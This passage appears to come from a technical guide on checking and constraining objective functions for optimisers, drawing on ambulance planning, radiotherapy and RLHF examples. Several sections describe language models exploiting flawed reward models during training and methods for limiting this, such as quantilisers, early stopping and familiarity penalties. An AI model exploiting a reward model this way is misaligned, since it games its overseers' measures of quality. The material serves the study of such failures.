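A second function can screen many more solutions than people can. It is most useful if it is built from different people's judgments using a different method. If the ambulance analyst built the first function from curves and weights, they could build the second by showing other managers pairs of whole plans and fitting a function to their choices. The second function is then less likely to share any errors in the first function's curves.

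Objectives can also be inferred from past decisions. In *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*, Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer use *inverse optimisation*, which takes the treatment plans doctors used and looks for objectives and weights that would make those plans close to optimal. They limit the number of objectives to keep the function simple. However, doctors' past plans are fairly ordinary, so a function learned from them may be just as unreliable for strange ones.

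The analyst should use a second function to choose which solutions people review, not to replace the reviewers. The analyst can score the optimiser's best 1,000 solutions with both functions and send reviewers the ones on which the functions differ most. They should also send a few on which the functions agree, in case both make the same mistake. The second function stops being an independent check once the optimiser starts using its scores.

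### Solutions that sit on a cutoff

Optimised solutions tend to cluster at cutoffs, so the analyst can count how many of a solution's levels lie very close to each cutoff and compare the counts with those for ordinary solutions. If 14 of the 40 districts in the best ambulance plan have predicted response times between 7.8 and 8 minutes, compared with three today, the function probably rewards meeting the eight-minute cutoff more than it rewards speed.

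This pattern is sometimes correct, since a plan that spends the whole budget should sit exactly on the budget limit. The analyst can check this by altering the solution slightly and asking the managers whether they would gladly accept a small loss elsewhere to bring those 14 districts down to seven minutes. If they would, the cutoff misstates their judgment; otherwise it can stay.

### Re-runs within the elicited ranges

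Elicitation usually gives a range for each number, but the function uses only one value from it. The analyst should check whether another value from that range would have led to a different solution.

In the earlier example with speed and cost, the managers' answers left the weight for speed between about 0.43 and 0.67, and the ranking of the two new plans, E and F, reverses at about 0.56. If the managers prefer F, the range shrinks to between 0.43 and 0.56, and this one comparison narrows it more than another round of general questions about weights would.

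Ten uncertain numbers, each set to the top or bottom of its range, give 1,024 combinations. Trying them all takes too long if each search is slow, so the analyst can instead draw all ten numbers at random from their ranges, run the search, and repeat. If a different solution would come out best in at least 5% of draws, 60 draws have about a 95% chance of finding it.

Cutoffs deserve as much attention as weights. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) used a weighted sum to score AI systems that plan radiotherapy, but gave a plan 0 if its highest dose exceeded 115% of the highest prescription. Increasing the weight on the most important goals left at least 93% of pairs of systems in the same order, while tightening the cutoff to 110% left between 76% and 89% in the same order. These percentages are calculated from the published rank correlations and ignore ties. They may understate the effect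 on an optimiser, because Nusrat and Thind rescored finished plans, and a new search could exploit the new cutoff.

### What each result should change

The fault that a check reveals determines which part of the function needs work.

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reject a solution for something that no criterion measures | Add a criterion or a constraint |
| Reviewers reject it for a very poor level on a criterion already in the function | Change that criterion's curve or the rule for combining scores |
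| Reviewers accept two solutions but prefer the one with the lower score | Elicit the weights again |
| Reviewers disagree with one another | Find out whether they want different things, and decide whose judgment the function should encode |
| The two functions disagree about ordinary options | Improve the data or the models before searching |
| The two functions separate only during the search | Stop the search earlier, and collect judgments of the solutions on which they differ |
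| Solutions collect on a cutoff and people would pay to move them off it | Replace the cutoff with a slope, or elicit the curve beyond it |
| The best solution changes within the elicited ranges | Ask people to compare the rival solutions |
| A solution made by people gets a higher score than the optimiser's best | Improve the search and leave the function alone |

The last result requires a good solution to compare with, and Nusrat and Thind's tests show why one is worth keeping. They had stored a plan that met every strict dose goal for each of 25 difficult cases. The AI systems and simpler scripts they tested submitted a plan for every case, but 24% of these plans missed a goal that the stored plan had met. One of the scripts still failed on the same six cases when it was allowed up to ten times as many search steps. The goals were achievable and the search had finished, so the fault lay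 in the objectives the script gave the optimiser.

After any change to the function, the analyst has to run the optimiser again, because the new function will have a new best solution, which may have a new fault. The next review also needs new problems, because a function corrected until it passes 60 particular cases will pass them whether or not it works on others.

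## Limiting the optimiser when the function is uncertain

After 60 independent reviews without a rejection, an optimiser might still produce an unacceptable solution about one time in 20. The managers' answers may also fit several weights, each with a different best plan. An analyst who can't remove these doubts can still change how the optimiser uses the function.

### Choosing the plan with the smallest possible regret

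Many functions may fit the managers' answers, and methods such as UTA pick one of them. An analyst can instead keep the whole set and look for a plan that wouldn't be a bad mistake under any function in it.

Suppose the managers have three station plans, each scored for safety and economy. Their answers put the weight on safety between 0.3 and 0.7, and the rest of the weight goes to economy.

| Plan | Safety | Economy | Total if safety has a weight of 0.3 | Total if safety has a weight of 0.7 | Largest regret |
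|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The *regret* of choosing a plan is how much better the best plan would have been. If the managers choose A and the right weight for safety is 0.3, they get 0.41 when B would have given them 0.69, so their regret is 0.28. B carries the same risk if the right weight is at the other end of the range. C's regret is never more than 0.09.

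The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is C. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of functions that fit the answers, the rule selects

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \; \max_{x' \in X} \; [U(x') - U(x)]$$

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) made this calculation practical for very large sets of options. Its program keeps a short list of rival options, each paired with a function that favours it. The program finds the option with the least regret against this list, then searches for the rival and function that give that option the most regret. If this regret is higher than the list produced, the program adds the new pair and repeats. In a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations, the list needed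 63 entries and the calculation took 15 seconds.

Minimax regret can be too cautious, because it ignores how likely each function is. If the managers thought there was a 90% chance that the right weight for safety was 0.7 and a 10% chance that it was 0.3, plan A would have an expected score of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for C. Boutilier and colleagues reply that reasonable probabilities are often hard to obtain for a wide range of users, and that a good average does little for someone whose own result is far from the best.

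Oddly, adding a losing option can also change the rule's winner. Suppose B doesn't exist and C scores only 0.52 on economy. C then has a largest regret of 0.11 and A has 0.13, so C wins. Now add a plan that scores 1.0 on safety and 0.1 on economy. Its largest regret is 0.17, so it loses, but it raises C's largest regret to 0.15, so A wins.

### Asking the question that shrinks the regret

If the largest regret is too high, the analyst can ask the managers another question. The most useful question is usually about the current choice and its strongest rival. C is the current choice, and A is one of the two plans that could beat it by 0.09, so the analyst asks the managers to compare C with A.

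If the managers prefer A, the weight on safety must be above about 0.57. A is then the best plan for every remaining weight, and the regret falls to 0. If they prefer C, the weight is below about 0.57 but B could still be better, so the analyst asks them to compare C with B. Either answer settles the choice, so the managers answer at most two questions and don't need to work out the exact weight.

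Boutilier and colleagues tested this idea with lottery questions, in which someone chooses between an option and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst possible option. The answer shows whether an unknown number in the function is above or below a given level. Their program considered only the numbers that affect the current choice or its strongest alternative, picked the one with the widest range, and asked about the middle of that range.

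In the car-rental problem, the largest regret started at about 18% of the best option's value. It fell below 2% after 80 questions and to almost zero after 160. In a house-buying problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Always asking about the most uncertain number worked much less well, because many of those questions were about combinations that no available option had.

Calculating the exact regret took 83 seconds per question in the car-rental problem. With a five-second limit, the program could only approximate the regret, but its questions were almost as effective. The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, although that many might be reasonable for a decision about ambulance stations.

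These results come from simulated users who always answered accurately. A real person's mistake can permanently rule out the correct function. Suppose the right weight for safety is 0.6, but the managers wrongly say they prefer C to A. If they then prefer C to B, the calculated regret of C is 0, although A is really better by 0.02. The loss is small here because A and C are nearly equal. A strongly biased answer could do more damage, so the analyst might rule out only weights that contradict an answer by a clear margin. This would be safer but would leave a wider range of weights and require more questions.

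Boutilier and colleagues also assume the form of the function and ask only about the numbers in it. If every function in the set leaves out crew training, the regret of a plan with untrained crews can fall to 0. No search method can recover a criterion that every function leaves out, although some can limit the harm.

### Maximising the worst case

*Preference robust optimisation* also keeps a set of possible functions, but it chooses the option whose lowest score across the set is highest. *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2022) traces the approach to Armbruster and Delage (2015). The analyst builds the set from general assumptions, such as "more safety is never worse", and from people's comparisons of options.

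The lowest possible scores of plans A, B and C are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.60, so this rule also picks C. But the two rules can disagree. If the analyst improves plan A, raising its economy score from 0.2 to 0.45, its total will range from 0.585 to 0.765.

| Plan | Lowest possible score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Improved A | 0.585 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.410 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.600 | 0.165 |

The worst-case rule still chooses C, and minimax regret now chooses the improved A. C is at most 0.015 better than A and can be up to 0.165 worse. The worst-case rule suits cases that need a guaranteed minimum, such as a service that would lose its licence if it fell below some score. For most other decisions, it gives up too much for a slightly higher minimum.

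The guarantee also depends on whether the set contains the right function. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary customer choosing between two phones. The customer's true function scores the phones 1.980 and 1.970. A standard formula with a plausible setting scores them 1.723 and 1.724, which reverses their order. If the analyst considered only standard formulas like this one, the set might leave out the customer's real preferences.

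To avoid this, Wu and colleagues allow any function that meets two broad conditions. The function must never fall when a criterion improves, and a mix of two acceptable options must also be acceptable. The second condition is reasonable for investments but can fail elsewhere. The ambulance managers might accept a fully staffed station in either of two towns but reject a half-staffed station in each. A broader set of functions is less likely to exclude the right one, but it usually makes the worst case worse and the choice more cautious.

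### Picking at random from the best of a trusted range

Both rules still search every permitted option for the one that looks best. If every function in the set scores some strange plan too highly, either rule may select it. Another approach is to start from options that people trust and limit how far the optimiser can move away from them.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a method called a *quantiliser*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each option under some trusted process, such as a person's ordinary choices. It ranks the options by their encoded scores and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of this distribution, for example the top 10% when $q = 0.1$.

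This limits the harm from errors in the function. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of option $x$ under the base distribution and $c(x)$ the harm that the function misses. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ makes an option at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected harm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] \le \sum_x \frac{p(x)}{q}\, c(x) = \frac{\text{expected harm under the base distribution}}{q}$$

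Suppose the base distribution consists of plans that experienced ambulance planners might draw up, and one in 1,000 has a serious fault that the function can't detect. The chance of choosing a faulty plan is at most 1% with $q = 0.1$ and at most 10% with $q = 0.01$. With $q = 0.001$, the limit rises to 100%. The chance reaches these limits only if the function ranks all the faulty plans near the top. If the fault is unrelated to the score, the chance stays at one in 1,000.

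Applying the method to the earlier example, in which the reward model overrates very detailed answers, shows how $q$ affects quality.

| Fraction $q$ | Average score | Average true value | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (an ordinary answer) | 0.0 | 0.0 | The base level |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 10 times the base level |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 100 times the base level |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1,000 times the base level |

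Here a moderate fraction gives better answers than a small one, and much better answers than choosing the highest-scoring of a million, whose true value averages −0.9. But if the reward model were accurate, a fraction of 10% would give worse answers than a smaller one, because true value would keep rising with the score. The best $q$ therefore depends on how wrong the reward model is, which the person choosing $q$ doesn't know.

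Picking the best of ten random answers satisfies the same tenfold limit, since ten draws make any answer at most ten times as likely to appear. But its average score is 1.5, compared with 1.8 for a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$. This fits Taylor's result that quantilising is optimal among methods that keep the harm within this limit.

### What the guarantee requires

The base distribution must be fairly safe. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post by Ryan Carey, gives a reason to base it on human behaviour. People may forget some possible failures when they specify a goal, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is weaker if people avoid a mistake only because they aren't yet able to make it, since the base distribution would then need to change as their abilities did.

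The harm also has to be zero or positive for every option. Suppose half of all plans turn out one point better than their scores and half one point worse. The average error is 0, and ten times 0 is still 0, but a quantiliser could easily choose mostly from the worse half. The analyst must therefore count only the harm, without subtracting the gains from plans that turn out better than their scores.

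The limit applies to a single decision. If a system makes three decisions in a row and quantilises each one separately with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of three actions can be up to $10^3$, or 1,000, times as likely as under the base distribution. A dangerous sequence that people would take by accident once in 10,000 attempts might then occur once in ten. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and this multiplication is one reason for caution about long tasks.

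A quantiliser also can't find a plan that the trusted process would never produce. Carey argues that it improves on imitating people only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. If the best actions are extremely rare, $q$ must be so small that the guarantee is useless. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more a theoretical tool than a design people could build.

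Despite these limits, a quantiliser deals well with the isolated errors that Cross and colleagues describe. In their railway example with 20 switches, a maximiser would choose the one overrated crash every time. A quantiliser that draws from the top 1% of the roughly one million states would choose it about once in 10,000 attempts, even though the proxy still overrates it.

### Stopping a search before it goes too far

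Developers can also limit optimisation by stopping training early. The training score usually keeps rising, so they need a separate signal, such as a control score, to tell when to stop.

*EvalStop* (2026) tests this idea for computing platforms that train language models for many customers. It stops a run when the model's scores on separate tests suggest that training is exploiting the reward model. In simulations, 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting the reward model, and it wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. It reduced wasted computing by 22% on workloads dominated by training against a reward model. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point and stopping when the training loss levelled off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or detected only about half as many bad ones.

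No one has yet tested the method on records of real training. It also depends on the separate tests, so it would let training continue if the model got worse in a way those tests didn't measure.

No single stopping point suits all the quality curves that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes. If quality falls from the start, even a short search makes the result worse. If quality falls and later recovers, stopping at the first decline means missing the recovery.

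### Penalising distance from familiar options

A penalty can limit the optimiser throughout the search instead of stopping it at one point. The usual KL penalty lowers the reward by a multiple of the model's divergence from a reference model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising this multiple from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the training score but led judges to prefer the model's answers more often.

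Capping the reward had a similar effect. Much of the apparent improvement at very high reward scores may be error, so ignoring it can help. But a capped reward curve that rose slowly, climbed abruptly and then flattened still led to reward hacking later in training, so the researchers recommend one that rises quickly at first and flattens gradually.

A KL penalty applies to how often the model gives each answer, whether or not the reward model judges that answer correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that such penalties can be too conservative, because they also discourage good answers that are slightly unusual. They instead lower the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks:

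$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{unfamiliarity}$$

A small neural network, trained to predict how the reward model represents ordinary answers internally, is used to measure unfamiliarity. It predicts badly for answers unlike those it has seen, so a large prediction error suggests that the reward model may be unreliable too. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

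Yu and colleagues used a language model with three billion parameters to write up to 512 answers to each question, then selected the one with the highest adjusted score. The questions had known correct answers, so the researchers didn't need another model to judge quality. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the number of answers where that percentage was highest and then at 512.

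| Test | Reward only | Reward with penalty | Familiarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, which supplied the ordinary answers for training the network. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better. The reward model made the choices worse on those tests, and the penalty only partly made up for it.

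The penalty may improve results partly by detecting badly formatted answers, as well as unreliable scores, because familiar answers tend to follow the required format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though it ignored the format. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

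The penalty needs some tuning. On GSM8K, a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.2$) raised the final result by only about one percentage point, while $\lambda = 0.8$ raised it by almost ten. A more powerful prediction network gave slightly worse results, apparently because it also predicted strange answers well and so no longer flagged them as unfamiliar.

A distance penalty cannot correct an error that is already common among ordinary answers. If the reward model overrates a confident tone and many ordinary answers sound confident, the optimiser can exploit this without producing unusual answers. The penalty also discourages original solutions, even ones people would love. In radiotherapy, Fredriksson limited the search more selectively by using a reference plan to prevent specific doses from getting worse while still allowing improvements.

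### Showing people a set of undominated solutions

The optimiser can also leave the final trade-off to people, so that nobody has to state a weight. One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The optimiser removes dominated plans and shows people the rest, or a sample of them. None of plans A, B and C dominates another, so the managers would see all three. The optimiser would remove a fourth plan that scored 0.5 on both criteria, because C dominates it.

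*Projections onto the Pareto surface in multicriteria radiation therapy optimization* (Bokrantz and Miettinen, 2015) describes how a doctor or planner can choose a radiotherapy plan. The software first calculates a set of undominated plans. The doctor or planner then moves a slider for each objective, and the software mixes the doses of the calculated plans to match. People can usually find an acceptable plan this way within tens of minutes.

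A mix of undominated plans may itself be dominated. Calculating more plans reduces this error, but in the worst case the number needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In studies with five to ten objectives, using fewer than about 20 plans left errors above 10%, and getting errors below 5% took up to about 75 plans.

Bokrantz and Miettinen added another search after the person had chosen a mix of treatment plans, to look for a plan at least as good as that mix on every objective. In tests on two patient cases with three ways of delivering the radiation, this search cut the mean dose to healthy organs by an average of 3.1 Gy compared with the chosen mix.

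They warn, however, that a clinician could judge the new plan worse even though it was better on every objective, because the objectives omit things that matter, such as the three-dimensional shape of the dose. In a second version, they also prevented the dose-volume histograms from getting worse. This reduced the average improvement to 2.0 Gy and still did not account for the shape of the dose.

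People who review whole plans may notice a missing criterion, but the optimiser may already have removed the plan they want. Suppose it compares ambulance plans only on speed and cost. A plan that spends an extra £1 million on training, with no effect on speed, is dominated by the same plan without the training, so the optimiser removes it before the managers see it. If they notice that none of the remaining plans includes enough training, they will have to add that criterion and run the search again.

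Errors in the individual scores remain a problem. If the travel-time model greatly underestimates travel times for one plan, that plan is likely to look undominated. The managers can reject it only if they recognise that its predicted times are implausible.

### Alternating between searching and asking

An analyst can show people one solution instead of a complete set, ask what they would change, and search again. People then learn what is possible as they go and spend less time on trade-offs that don't matter.

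Developers can do something similar with reward models by training a language model, collecting new comparisons of its answers, retraining the reward model on them and repeating. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulations with a gold-standard reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation decreased from one round to the next because the new comparisons covered the kinds of answer the search had reached. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, but it left less room for the model to improve.

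The first solution people see may also influence which one they finally choose. Buchanan and Corner tested this in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997). They compared two methods on a decision with three objectives and a continuous range of solutions. One, named after Zionts and Wallenius, usually gives people a fixed starting solution. The other, *free search*, lets people explore the possible solutions in any order.

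The starting solution significantly affected the outcome of the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect on the outcome of free search. Free search may still involve anchoring, since the experiment could have missed a small effect and people may bring starting points of their own. Buchanan and Corner suggest that the structure of a method strongly influences how much it anchors people. Sun and colleagues conclude that flexible starting points and repeated feedback can help.

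An analyst who uses a fixed starting solution can repeat the process from a very different one. This takes more of people's time, and Sun and colleagues warn that repeated counter-anchors can tire people and that implausible ones can make them overcorrect. Both starting plans should therefore be realistic. If the ambulance managers reach different final plans from a cheap starting plan and a fast one, the analyst can show them both results and ask which they prefer.
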